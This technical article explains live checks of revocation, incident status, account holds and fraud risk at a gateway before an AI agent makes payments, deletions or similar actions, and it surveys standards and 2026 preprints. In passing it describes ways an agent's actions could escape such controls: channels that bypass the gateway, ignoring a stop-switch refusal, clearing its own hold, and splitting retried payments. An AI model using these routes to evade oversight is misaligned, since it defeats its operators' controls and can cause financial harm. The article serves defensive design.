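# Checking revocation, incidents, account state and fraud risk before an AI agent acts

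## What a live state check adds to a permission

An AI agent is a language-model system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools on someone's behalf. Organisations limit agents much as they limit employees and ordinary programs, by giving them an identity, granting them certain permissions and requiring a person's approval for costly steps. These controls are all decided before the agent acts. A live state is a fact that can change after those decisions and affect whether the action may still proceed, such as whether an account is frozen. In a live state check, software reads such facts immediately before a high-impact action, meaning one whose effect is costly, external or hard to undo. Such actions are usually payments, deletions or changes to production systems.

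Suppose a company's agent pays supplier invoices. At 10:00 a manager approves a $12,000 payment to a supplier. At 10:05 the finance team puts the supplier's record on hold because someone has used an unrecognised device to change its bank details. At 10:07 the agent sends the payment request with an access token, a digital credential that is still valid.

The payment passes every ordinary control. It passes authentication because the token belongs to the agent presenting it, and the scope check because the token covers supplier payments of this size. It passes the approval check because a manager with the right to approve this amount for this supplier did so seven minutes earlier. The payment is still wrong, because the hold means that nobody has yet established where the money would go. It would be wrong even if the supplier turned out to have changed its own details from a new laptop.

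None of these controls has malfunctioned. *Provable Authority* (2026), a paper by the company ChainIT on its own authorisation protocol, explains that a credential's signature and expiry date show that someone issued it, that nobody has altered it and that its stated period has not run out, but not whether it has since been revoked. Even a revocation check would miss the supplier hold, because in the example nobody has revoked anything. The token and the approval both stand, and the hold is recorded in a supplier database that neither of them refers to.

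### The path of one action

Between the agent's plan and the movement of money, a well-governed payment passes through several components.

1. The agent proposes the action. It produces a structured request that names the tool, the payee, the amount and the invoice. Nothing outside the agent has changed yet.
2. The request reaches the gateway, the component that every governed action must pass through and that enforces the decision. The gateway holds the payment until it has a decision to enforce.
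3. The gateway forwards the request to the policy engine, the component that decides whether the action may proceed. The engine selects the rules that apply to a supplier payment of $12,000.
4. The policy engine assembles the facts that those rules require. Some arrive with the request, such as the agent's identity and a reference to the manager's approval. Others the engine must fetch from state sources, the systems that it queries for live states. A state source is authoritative if the fact originates there. The company's supplier register is authoritative for the hold, and last night's export of the register is a copy.
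5. The policy engine returns its decision, and the gateway either blocks the payment or permits this one payment now (a narrower thing than the manager's approval).
6. The gateway dispatches the request to the target system, here the bank's payment interface. The effect follows when the bank commits the transfer.

The example goes wrong when the engine gathers its facts. The request includes the token and the approval, but it doesn't show whether there is a hold. Unless a rule tells the engine to check the supplier register, its decision will be correct for the facts it has, but those facts will be incomplete.

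Standards documents use other names for these parts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) calls the component that decides a policy decision point, the one that enforces the decision a policy enforcement point, and the source from which facts are retrieved a policy information point. NIST's *Glossary* for its later work on zero trust, an approach to security in which no request is trusted by default, splits the decision point into a policy engine, which decides, and a policy administrator, which carries out the decision by sending commands to the enforcement point. This distinction matters more to people who buy or build these products than to someone tracing a single payment.

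A gateway can check only the actions that pass through it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the agent cannot call the target system. A separate connector holds the credentials and must obtain a current go-ahead before using them. The paper acknowledges that a direct database edit or a payment channel outside the gateway would escape every check. It is a preprint, and two of its authors give addresses at a company with the same name as the kind of control it describes, so a commercial interest is likely.

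How often the system checks also matters. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, argue that systems should decide whether to allow each tool call when it occurs, rather than relying on a broad credential granted when the agent starts up. They trace this to complete mediation, an old security principle under which a system checks every access at the point of use. Vendors have begun to sell products that do this. Biometric Update's *Runtime authorization becomes the next layer of AI agent security*, a trade report from July 2026, describes one from the identity-security firm Delinea that, by the company's account, evaluates database queries and other tool calls before the agent executes them. An agent that needs to read a production database would then not automatically be able to delete records from it.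 But checking every action doesn't guarantee that the system checks live state. A gateway could check each of the agent's payments and still send the $12,000 if its rules used only what came with the request.

### Who is acting, what they may do, and whether the conditions hold

A single "access granted" result tends to combine three questions that are useful to separate: who is acting, what they were permitted to do, and whether the conditions for using that permission hold now.

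Authentication identifies who is acting, but sometimes only in part, because an agent's action can involve several parties. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it calls on, and the tool that carries out the operation. In the payment example, these would be the manager, the company, the payment agent, perhaps a helper that matches invoices to orders, and the bank's interface. When a gateway recognises the payment agent, this identifies the software that sent the request but not whose authority the software is exercising.

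What the actor was permitted to do depends on the token's scope, the delegation (the grant by which a person or organisation lets the agent use part of their authority) and any approval. Technical access is a poor guide to permission. As Bhadane and colleagues write, "An API right is not business standing." In their example, a junior underwriter's software lets him approve an insurance policy on a property worth $8.2 million, although the insurer's rules reserve that decision for a senior colleague. That approval was defective from the start, regardless of any later change in circumstances.

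Their other illustration is a different kind of case. A claims agent may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one at $4,800. Before the money goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was sound when the agent gave it, so even a complete investigation of who gave it and under what rule would reveal no fault. Only a check of the claim's current state would reveal the problem. The supplier payment is also this kind of case.

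Shorter token lifetimes only partly solve the problem, by limiting how long a withdrawn permission can survive. A token that the company issued at 10:04 with a life of five minutes is still valid at 10:07. Renewing it would not reflect the hold either, unless the issuer checked the supplier register first, which would itself be a live state check.

Revoking the agent's token at 10:05 would have stopped the payment, but it would also have stopped the agent from paying every other supplier, when the problem was with one supplier and not with the agent's authority. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), a preprint on agent systems that queue work and resume it later, tests both revocation of a grant and changes to the thing the grant concerned. A dispatcher that looked only for revocation passed every cancellation test and failed every test in which the target had changed in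 the meantime. The preprint's own tests of software behaviour show that one check cannot replace the other, but they do not show how often either event occurs in practice.

The target system can sometimes enforce a condition itself, and it is then probably the best place for the check. If the bank's interface rejected payments to held suppliers, the gateway would not need to check for holds. But the hold is recorded in the company's register, which the bank cannot access. Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe the same loss of information at a different boundary in their survey preprint, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. In the case they describe, a user permits an agent to send one summary to one named person, the system turns this into a general permission to send mail, and the mail service then validates the credential correctly without any record of the restriction.

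### Attribute-based access control and usage control

The idea that permission should depend on circumstances is older than language models. Early access control used lists of who may open what. The owner decided once, and the entry stayed until someone removed it. Attribute-based access control replaces the list with rules over properties. Hu and colleagues define it as a method that grants or denies a request based on attributes of the subject (who asks), attributes of the object (what the request concerns), environment conditions, and policies written in terms of these. Their running example is a rule that lets nurse practitioners in a cardiology department view the records of heart patients. When a nurse changes department, her attributes change and so does her access, without anyone editing the rule.

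Environment conditions are the part of the model that most resembles a live state. Hu and colleagues describe them as dynamic factors, independent of subject and object, such as time, location and the current threat level, and note that they may change faster than subject and object attributes. A declared security incident fits this definition well, but the supplier hold belongs to one particular supplier, so it is an object attribute in their scheme. Live states therefore fall into more than one of the model's categories, but they can all change between approval and effect.

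Attribute-based control still leaves open when the evaluation should happen, and how often. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, took up that gap. In the classic view, they observed, a system checks before it grants access, and the access then persists without further checks. Their model adds decisions that continue during use. For a subject *s*, an object *o* and a right *r*, the check before use has the form

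allowed(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ preA(ATT(*s*), ATT(*o*), *r*)

where ATT stands for the current attributes and preA for the authorisation rule. The arrow makes the rule a necessary condition and not a sufficient one, so that a system can add further requirements. The check during use is

stopped(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(*s*), ATT(*o*), *r*)

which means that if the ongoing rule onA ceases to hold, the system ends the use. Put the payment agent for *s*, the supplier's record for *o* and the right to pay for *r*. At 10:00 the rule "the supplier is not on hold" is true. At 10:05 an attribute of *o* changes, the rule becomes false, and the right to pay lapses, although nobody has touched the agent or its token.

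In the model, an attribute is mutable if the use itself alters it, as each payment reduces the remaining budget. Attributes that only an administrator can alter are called immutable, which is slightly misleading because they can still change, as the supplier hold did at 10:05. An ongoing check detects both kinds of change. Park and Sandhu also include conditions about the whole system, such as whether its security status is normal, high alert or under attack. Their example of an ongoing authorisation is continuing to check revocation status during use, which they described at the time as rarely implemented.

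Applying this to payments takes some adjustment. A system can keep checking while someone watches a film, but a bank transfer is almost instantaneous, and once the bank has committed it there may be nothing left to stop. The system therefore needs to keep checking between approval and the moment the transfer takes effect. Park and Sandhu also deliberately left a practical question outside their model. They wrote in a footnote that decisions based on attributes need a trusted source of timely values, and they treated this as a matter of implementation. When an agent is about to send $12,000, most of the difficulty is in getting those values from a source it can trust.

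### Why agents are a harder case than people

*Provable Authority* lists the events that call for fresh verification, such as the start of a payment or an update to a sanctions list, and treats them the same way whether a person or an agent is acting. A clerk who paid the supplier at 10:07 would make the same mistake as an agent who did.

The clerk, however, would have had a fair chance of noticing the hold. Someone who releases a payment by hand will often open the supplier's record to do it, and may have heard a colleague mention the hold. An agent that calls a payment interface gets only what the interface returns. Human work contains many informal checks that nobody wrote down as controls, and automation removes them without anyone having decided to. The agent's speed makes the missing check more harmful. If it releases one payment every two seconds, and the finance team needs ten minutes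 to realise that something is wrong and reach whoever can stop it, the agent will have sent 300 payments by then.

A task can also outlast the conditions under which it began. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report and queues it for delivery; a changed contact or a withdrawn approval may invalidate the message while it waits. *Nexus* (2026), a preprint on a system for running agents across cloud services and devices, reports a small experiment with a later check. In six runs, the agent's task began with full authority, and the experimenters withdrew the grant during a file read. All six runs finished the read but failed before the system created the command to write. The software handling the task still held the context it had captured at the start, and the write would have gone ahead if the system had relied on that context. Six runs under staged conditions are little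 evidence of reliability.

When an agent delegates parts of its task, the problem spreads to other agents, which can continue after the first has changed its plan. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with authority to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. Both credentials remain valid throughout. The second purchase should have been stopped because the shared limit was already used up, but that fact exists only in a record that both agents would have to consult.

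The last difficulty is that an agent forms its plan as it goes. In conventional software, an engineer can find the line of code that sends a payment and put a check in front of it. An agent selects its tools after seeing intermediate results, so the person who grants the authority often cannot say which actions will follow, let alone which facts they will depend on. Retries may also be hard to recognize because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent may change the arguments, split the request or switch to another tool after a timeout. A $12,000 payment could come back as two of $6,000, with different rules applying to each. This is a strong reason to attach live state checks to actions at the gateway rather than to steps in a plan that does not yet exist.

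### Four families of live state

Four kinds of state most often matter for a high-impact action. Revocation concerns the actor's authority and is the withdrawal of a credential, a delegation or an agent's registration before it expires. Incident status concerns the surroundings, such as whether the company has declared a security breach or an outage that makes payments temporarily unsafe. Account state is the standing of the parties and accounts involved in the action, such as a frozen account or a supplier on hold. Fraud risk is an estimate, based on signals such as an unfamiliar device, of the chance that the transaction is not what it appears to be.

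The families overlap. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a preprint that proposes a formal model of changing authority, lets a single field of runtime state affect what authority the agent has, whether a particular action may go ahead, and whether the action is feasible at all. The supplier example shows why it is worth checking more than one family. The hold is account state, but an earlier fraud signal produced it. Between the change of bank details and 10:05, the supplier's record still showed no problem, and only a fraud risk check could have stopped the payment.

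## Choosing which states must gate an action

The supplier payment went wrong because no rule required the policy engine to check the supplier register. Someone has to decide beforehand, for each kind of action, which facts the engine must check. Requiring it to check everything is no remedy, because a large company keeps thousands of changeable facts and most have no bearing on any given payment. One workable procedure for choosing the facts has five steps.

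1. List the actions that commit something, meaning that they change a system, move money or send information to someone.
2. Class each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible.
3. Ask which fact, had it changed a minute ago, would make the action wrong.
4. Name the authoritative source of that fact and who may set it.
5. Decide what the gateway does when the reading is adverse.

The list should be based on what the agent's tools and credentials can do, which is often more than their designers intended. A database tool meant for reports may accept a query that looks like a read but calls a function that writes data.

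### How far an action can be undone

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes, one of which is for actions that change nothing. An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly, as with setting a flag. It is compensable if a further step can make the result acceptable at a bounded cost, as with booking a ticket that the buyer can cancel for a fee. It is irreversible if neither is possible, as with settling a payment or deleting unique data without a backup. The class indicates how much checking is worthwhile beforehand. A payment warrants more than a flag because a mistake can't be corrected after the payment settles.

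*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a stricter test for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the actor must already be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. An email to a customer fails the last condition even if the sender can delete the stored copy. Waghmare and Sufi are also wary of compensation that exists only in principle, because the availability of a refund does not show that the consequences are bounded.

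Their experiments show that an action's class can change over time. Restoring a file from a saved copy brought back the original contents but erased what a second writer had since added. When reversing an action depends on a backup, whether that backup exists is also a live state. In their design, the system must confirm the backup before the action, and if it cannot, the action returns to its more severe class.

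Classing is a matter of judgement, and reviewers will differ. In a preprint from Two Much Labs, the company that publishes the classifier, one of the two authors rated 148 tools from their registry, working mostly from AI suggestions. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft class, 67 were more severe and six were less severe. The comparison doesn't show which ratings were right, but it is a good reason to write down the grounds for each class and to choose the more severe class when in doubt. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that only 27 of the 435 works it coded offer any rollback mechanism, so it is safer to assume that an action cannot be undone until someone has built the undo and tried it.

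### Finding the fact and its owner

The question about a minute ago helps identify facts that can change after approval. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists several possible changes: evidence may expire, operational state may change, a new policy version may replace the old one, the approval may cover an earlier version of the action, or someone may have modified the action itself. For the $12,000 payment, this means checking the supplier hold, the remaining budget and the version of the invoice that the manager saw. Each state should be specific enough for an engine to look up, such as a hold in the register rather than an impression that the supplier seems risky.

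A state should gate an action only if some possible value of it would change the decision. The speed of the bank's interface doesn't qualify, because a slow interface may make a payment fail but doesn't change whether it is the right payment to make.

Asking who is allowed to set a fact can reveal that a check relying on it is weak. For example, a payment agent that can write to the supplier register can clear the hold that should stop it. More people can safely be allowed to impose a hold than to lift one, because imposing a hold by mistake delays a payment, while lifting one by mistake may send the money to a thief.

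*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* separates account and platform state from agent behaviour. It treats account state as an external operating condition and calculates behaviour from event logs over a period of time. A hold is a recorded fact that whoever owns it can clear, whereas erratic behaviour is an inference about the agent. The paper tests its model only in simulated trading, so the case for this separation rests on argument rather than a measured benefit.

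The argument is clearest when a company merges everything into one risk score. Suppose a hold adds 0.4 to the score, erratic behaviour adds up to 0.6, and the gateway refuses any action that reaches 0.7. A well-behaved agent paying a held supplier scores 0.4, and the money goes out. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes separate mandatory gates instead:

permit = G₁ ∧ G₂ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ

Each G is one required check, and a single failure blocks the action even if every other check passes. Scores are still useful for monitoring and for routing cases to people, but they cannot override a failed check.

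### What an adverse reading does

Blocking is only one possible response. Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) specifies a system that intercepts agents' actions before they execute and returns one of five decisions. The payment company could use them as follows.

- Allow: the action proceeds unchanged. The register shows no hold, the approval stands, and the gateway sends the $12,000.
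- Deny: the gateway blocks the action, and nothing happens at the target. The supplier is on hold.
- Modify: the action proceeds with changed parameters. During a data breach, the agent asks for a customer's full record and receives it without the bank details.
- Step-up: the action waits for a person's approval. The supplier changed its bank details yesterday, so someone in finance must telephone the supplier and confirm them.
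- Defer: the action waits because the available information is insufficient, ambiguous or conflicting. A fraud review of the new bank details is still running.

Step-up and defer both pause the action, but step-up needs a person's decision, while defer may need only a missing fact. If the company sends every deferred payment to a manager, the manager will be approving payments on the same incomplete information that made the engine defer them. Errico requires a time limit on deferrals, with denial as the default when it expires, and a cap on how many can build up in one session. Actions that do not depend on the deferred one should continue.

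Modifying an action needs care. Removing a field from a record narrows the action, but if the gateway changed the payee, the manager's approval would no longer cover the payment.

Using five outcomes is a design choice. *Faramesh* (2026) uses only permit, defer and deny, and its defer covers waiting for human approval, a policy update or outside confirmation. Errico's version has more industry backing. Vanta, a compliance-software company, says it donated the specification, which now has an industry group, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group*. That backing is not evidence that the scheme works better, and Errico leaves performance measurements to future studies.

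### A state may restrict an action but not authorise it

An adverse state can block or narrow an action, but a favourable state should not extend the agent's existing permission. When the finance team lifts the supplier hold, the agent may again make the payment that the manager approved, but not a larger one. Similarly, a low fraud score is not a reason to skip the manager's approval.

Zhou and Zhang explain why information and authority need separate treatment. In their example, a user permits an agent to send a report to a partner's designated contact. A trusted directory identifies that contact as Alice, while a document the agent has retrieved asks it to copy in Bob. Both are relevant to the task. The directory fills in a detail that the user's permission left open, but copying in Bob would disclose the report more widely, which only someone with authority over the report can approve.

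The system must check that a source has the authority to approve an action, even if it limits what the source can say. Zhou and Zhang describe a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". A "yes" from a source without that authority could still release confidential data. The system needs the same check for any state with a value such as "cleared".

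In the assurance-conditioned model, a person or organisation declares a ceiling on what an agent may do, and current conditions determine how much of that it may do now. In a severe market disruption, an agent that normally trades live might be restricted to smaller positions, required to get human approval, or limited to making recommendations. It can regain authority when conditions recover, but only up to the ceiling.

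One part of Errico's specification is hard to reconcile with this rule. Some actions that are forbidden by default can go ahead when the session's context shows that they match what the user wanted. In Errico's example, an agent deletes database records after the user has asked it to clean up their test data. Depending on the system's confidence, the outcome is a step-up or a direct allow. The step-up fits the rule because a person supplies the permission, but the direct allow fits only if policy already let users have test records deleted when they own the records and explicitly ask. Otherwise the permission would come from an inference about intent, which anyone able to plant text in the session could influence. The specification treats user prompts, documents and tool outputs as untrusted, so it is safer to write such exceptions into policy beforehand.

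### Four actions worked through

The table applies the procedure at an imaginary company. Another company could reasonably choose differently.

| Action | States to read | Authoritative source | Effect of an adverse reading | States left out, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer record (changes nothing, but discloses data) | Revocation of the agent's access; any data breach affecting these records | Identity system; incident system | Revoked: deny. Breach: modify, by removing sensitive fields | Account freeze and fraud risk: staff need to read the records of frozen and suspicious accounts |
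| Refund $50 (compensable) | Revocation; amount already refunded on the order; account freeze; agent's refund total today | Identity system; payments ledger; customer accounts | Revoked or fully refunded: deny. Partly refunded: modify to the balance. Frozen, or over the daily total: step-up | Fraud score: the daily total limits the loss. Incident status: this company's payment service already refuses refunds during an incident |
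| Pay a supplier $12,000 (irreversible once settled) | Revocation of the agent, delegation or approval; payments incident; supplier hold; recent change of bank details; remaining budget; fraud review | Identity and approval systems; incident system; supplier register; budget ledger; fraud service | Revoked, on hold or over budget: deny. Changed details: step-up. Incident or unfinished review: defer | Delivery of the goods: the manager confirmed it before approving, and a past delivery cannot later be undone |
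| Delete a production database (irreversible) | Whether the database is in production | Infrastructure inventory | Production or unlabelled: deny | All the others: no reading of them would make the deletion acceptable |

The last column matters as much as the second because, without a stored reason, a later reviewer cannot tell whether a gate was omitted deliberately or by oversight. *Trust Is Not a Score* counts a gate that does not apply as passed only if the policy version stores the scope of the omission and the reason for it.

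An agent that issues a $50 refund every two seconds gives away $1,500 a minute. The daily total is therefore on the list of states to check, even though a single refund seems too small to need a check.

The most destructive action, dropping a production database, requires checking the fewest live states. Errico forbids it in any context, and the sample rule in the specification blocks every command to drop a database. That rule needs no live state, but it also prevents agents from removing test databases. To permit that, the company must be able to tell test databases from production ones, so it must control who can relabel a production database as a test one.

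An outright ban is open to challenge, because *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) classes an over-broad deletion as compensable when someone can restore a snapshot. The ban is easier to defend for a busy production system, where restoring a snapshot would lose any orders that customers placed after it was taken.

### Too few states and too many

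*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how many violations a check misses when it examines only the final action. The benchmark has 100 workflows in which the final action breaks a rule because of something earlier, each paired with a harmless workflow that ends in the same action. For instance, sending a campaign draft to an outside marketing platform is routine unless an earlier step added internal pricing to the draft. A checker given only the final action caught 9 of the 100 violations, while one that also reconstructed the state of the workflow caught 96.

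The gap is partly built in, because the researchers kept only cases in which no single action revealed the violation. Their preprint shows how badly an action-only check does in such cases but not how common they are. A more useful result for choosing states is that a set of rules with access to the whole history, but no step for working out the facts that mattered, left 92% of these violations in place. The engine needs rules that specify which facts to look for, as well as access to the right system.

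This error is hard to notice in operation. Cong and colleagues also audited a company's marketing agent over four weeks. The agent completed 92% of its tasks and only 8% of outcomes broke policy, yet their measure of unresolved policy risk was 0.61. At the payment company, the first sign might be a supplier asking where its money is, even though the log shows that every check passed. After each wrong action, someone should find out whether any company system already held the decisive fact when the gateway sent the request. If so, that fact belongs on the list; otherwise, no live state check could have caught the error.

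Checking too many states causes problems that people notice immediately. Every extra source takes time to read and is one more system that can be down or wrong. The state-reconstructing checker in *LatentRiskBench* added a median of 430 milliseconds and about $0.0028 per action, with a 95th-percentile delay of 1.9 seconds. For 10,000 sequential record reads, the median delay would add up to about 72 minutes. The checker also flagged 6% of harmless workflows with the language model used for the main results, and 18% with another. A lookup in a supplier register would make different mistakes from a language model interpreting a log, but a fraud score involves much the same trade-off between catching risky actions and flagging harmless ones.

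Needless holds also take up the attention of the people who must clear them. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded tasks against several approval policies. A policy based only on whether an action reads or writes would have required approval 1,895 times, about 1.6 times per task. A guard that also tracked whether the agent had already read data in the session would have required it 1,904 times. Of the 29 recorded attacks that they could trace to a particular action, the guard would have held all 29 for approval and the simpler policy 18, although the whole gain came from treating web retrieval as a possible leak. These are projections from recordings of a single model, and no one approved or refused anything. They suggest that tracking one well-chosen state can add few approval requests to the many that a blanket rule already creates.

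The signs that a list is too long are growing queues, approvers who release nearly every hold unchanged, and teams asking for exemptions. An irrelevant state can also cause trouble after the decision. Bhadane and colleagues would have the gateway withdraw its permission for an action whenever a relevant state changes, so an overlong list would make it withdraw permission unnecessarily. These problems irritate people every day, while a missing state may go unnoticed for months, so the pressure will usually be to remove checks. A state that has not altered a decision in a year is a fair candidate for removal if the actions it guards are easy to repair. The revocation check should stay even if it goes just as long without stopping a payment.

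## Checking that authority has not been revoked

Before the gateway sends a high-impact action, a revocation check confirms that nobody has withdrawn the authority behind it. This is difficult because an agent's authority consists of several separate records, and a company can withdraw one while the others still appear valid.

### What can be withdrawn

The payment company could stop its agent in any of five ways, and each can leave something running.

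| What the company withdraws | How it happens | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|
| A token | The identity team cancels the credential that the agent is using | Any other token that the agent holds or can request |
| A delegation | The manager ends the grant that lets the agent make payments | Tokens that the agent obtained under the grant, if the issuer does not link them to it |
| The agent's registration | The identity team removes the agent from its list of approved software | Tokens already in circulation, and sub-agents with registrations of their own |
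| The account of the person it acts for | The manager leaves and the company disables the account | An agent that runs under its own identity |
| All of the agent's actions | An operator turns on a stop switch, and the gateway refuses everything the agent requests | Requests already dispatched, and any channel that bypasses the gateway |

Suppose the manager leaves on a Friday and the company disables their account that evening. On Saturday the agent requests a payment under a delegation the manager granted months ago. The agent's token belongs to its own identity, so checking the token correctly shows it is active. Only checking the manager's account, or the delegation if somebody remembered to end it, would stop the payment.

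A company can reduce the number of checks by having its identity system revoke every delegation and token that depends on a disabled account. One query may then cover several kinds of revocation. The company can easily test whether the links between these records work by disabling a test account and seeing whether the gateway refuses the agent.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a request to revoke all of a user's tokens. A security tool or an outside identity provider sends the request to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens. The server then revokes the user's tokens and makes the user log in again before it issues new ones. Tokens from a different authorization server would need a separate request.

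### Queries, status lists and short-lived credentials

The most direct way to find out whether authority has been revoked is to query its issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised this query for OAuth, a widely used framework for giving software limited access on someone's behalf.

1. The agent sends the payment request with its token.
2. The gateway passes the token to the authorization server and proves that it is entitled to ask about it.
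3. The server looks up the token and returns its current status.
4. The policy engine denies the payment if the token is inactive. If the token is active, the engine compares the rest of the reply with the request.

According to Richer, the reply for an active token can include the token's rights, who authorised it and which client (the software) received it. These details help the engine check for the other four kinds of withdrawal. For example, if the reply names the manager as the person who authorised the token, the engine can look up the manager's account next.

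The reply for an inactive token contains almost nothing. Payments NZ's *Token introspection clarification*, guidance for payment services in New Zealand, gives a sample in which the whole reply is `{ "active": false }`. That is enough for the gateway to deny the payment, but not to tell whether the token expired or was revoked. The agent may simply renew an expired token, whereas a revoked one is a reason for someone to look at what the agent has been doing.

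Querying the issuer before every action can put a heavy load on it, so some issuers publish a status list instead. In *OAuth Status List* (Looker, 2023), an early draft, the token refers to a list that describes the token's status. The gateway downloads the list and reads the token's entry. One download can cover thousands of tokens. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) develops the idea into a specification, which is now in the editing queue before publication as an internet standard. It covers JSON Web Tokens, a common format for access tokens, among others. The drawback of a status list is that if the issuer revokes a token after publishing the list, the token still looks valid in the gateway's copy.

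Short-lived credentials allow revocation without a lookup. The issuer gives the agent a token that lasts a few minutes, and revokes access by not issuing the next one. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a system that works this way. The agent keeps its access until the current token expires, as with the five-minute token in the supplier example, so short lifetimes are a useful backstop but a poor substitute for a query before each large payment.

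### Pushed security events

The system that revokes authority can also send a message to the systems that rely on that authority. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body for digital identity, announced final versions of three specifications for such messages. The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) defines how one system sends security events to another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events about sessions, the periods when a user or program is logged in. Risk Information Sharing and Coordination (RISC) defines events about account security. If the company ended the agent's session early, it would send a CAEP event, while RISC would cover a compromise of the manager's account.

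*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) includes a sample event for a session that a security policy ended after access attempts from several regions. The event's main fields are listed below.

| Field | Content in the sample | What the receiver can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` and `aud` | The transmitter and the intended receiver | Reject an event from an unknown sender or meant for someone else |
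| `jti` | A unique identifier for the event | Recognise a duplicate |
| `sub_id` | A session, a user and an organisation | Find the access that the event ends |
| `events` | The type `session-revoked` | Choose the right response |
| `initiating_entity` | `policy` | Tell an automatic revocation from an administrator's decision |
| `reason_admin` | A reference to the policy violation | Keep the reason for later review |
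| `event_timestamp` | 1615304991 | Establish when the revocation happened |
| `iat` | 1615305159 | Establish when the transmitter issued the event |

The two times, both in seconds, are 168 seconds apart. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a receiver should not treat the issue time as the time of revocation. An agent making a payment every two seconds would have made 84 payments in between, and a reviewer who looked only at `iat` would conclude that all 84 were authorized. The event time is an optional field, so a company should ask its identity provider to include it.

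*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, draft of July 2026) specifies how transmitters and receivers should handle these events. The payment company would handle the sample roughly as follows.

1. The receiver accepts the event over the web, either because the transmitter pushes it or because the receiver polls for new events.
2. It fetches the transmitter's public keys from the address in the transmitter's configuration and checks the signature.
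3. It confirms that the message holds one event, as the profile requires, and stores it.
4. It finds every agent whose access depends on the session in `sub_id`.
5. It instructs each gateway to refuse those agents, and each gateway confirms that it has done so.

The profile covers the first three steps. The company must handle the last two itself, and agents make those harder. The event identifies the right session if the agent works inside the manager's session, but if the agent has its own, the company needs a record that connects that session to the manager. CAEP has no event type specifically for the end of a delegation, although it has one for changes to a token's details and another for the revocation of a credential.

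The working group knew about the problem when it published these standards. At its meeting on 2 September 2025, one participant asked how anyone would revoke an agent's session and what harm that might do, and later suggested that agents might need new event types, according to *Call notes* (Tulshibagwale, 2025). The 2026 profile still describes only three uses: revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer comply with policy. An implementation has to support just one of them, so a product could conform to the profile without handling revoked sessions.

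A lack of events is also hard to interpret, because there may be nothing to report or the receiver may have lost its connection. The profile lets a receiver request a test event from the transmitter. A company that relies on pushed events should do this regularly, and should still query the issuer before its largest payments.

### Reading the stop switch with the policy decision

A stop switch is meant for cases where something is going wrong and nobody yet knows which credential or delegation is responsible. It works only if the gateway checks it before every action. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the policy engine checks the switch during the same request in which it decides whether to allow the action.

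In their example, a customer-support agent tries to email a summary to another company. The agent already has a credential that lasts a few minutes. It sends an authorisation request over a connection that proves its identity. On that same request, the engine evaluates the policy for this kind of email and checks whether an operator has used the switch to stop the agent. If so, the engine refuses the email immediately, even though the credential has minutes left. The system then records the decision.

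Because the two reads are combined, no action can pass the policy check and skip the switch. But every action also has to wait for the switch, so reading it must be fast. Oswal and Cadeddu add that operators hesitate to use a slow switch. If the system that holds the switch is down, the design refuses every action, so an outage in that one system stops all the agents.

In their example the decision goes back to the agent, which could ignore a refusal if it had its own access to the email server. The switch is safer if a separate connector holds the credentials, as Bhadane and colleagues propose. Even then, the switch can stop only the next action and can't recall an email that has already been sent.

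Employees of Aurite AI, the company that built the system, wrote the paper. They say that the system runs in a small number of private pilots and that they have no measured outcomes, so the design can be judged only on its reasoning. They also report that one component, which was supposed to verify records, verified nothing for 50 days while reporting that it was ready. Its reports were based on the absence of errors. A stop switch can fail in the same way, and the only convincing test is to turn it on and check that the gateway refuses a harmless action.

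### Why an acknowledgement does not prove enforcement

When a company has several gateways, each may keep its own copy of an agent's authority to save time. A revocation then has to reach every copy. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026), a paper prepared for a November 2026 conference, examines when a company can safely say that this has happened, and divides the process into six stages.

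- C0: the issuer records the revocation.
- C1: the transmitter queues a signed event.
- C2: the transmitter gets an acknowledgement that the event has arrived.
- C3: the receiver verifies the event and stores it durably.
- C4: every gateway that might accept the delegation installs a refusal and returns a receipt.
- C5: no forbidden effect occurs through any of those gateways during a stated observation period.

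For a delegation *e*, a set of gateways *G*(*e*) and an observation period *W*, the revocation is complete when

C0(*e*) ∧ C4(*g*, *e*) ∧ C5(*g*, *e*, *W*) for every *g* in *G*(*e*)

C1 to C3 do not appear in the formula because they only track progress. The result applies only to the listed gateways, an agreed set of calls and a finite period, so it can't rule out an effect through an unlisted gateway.

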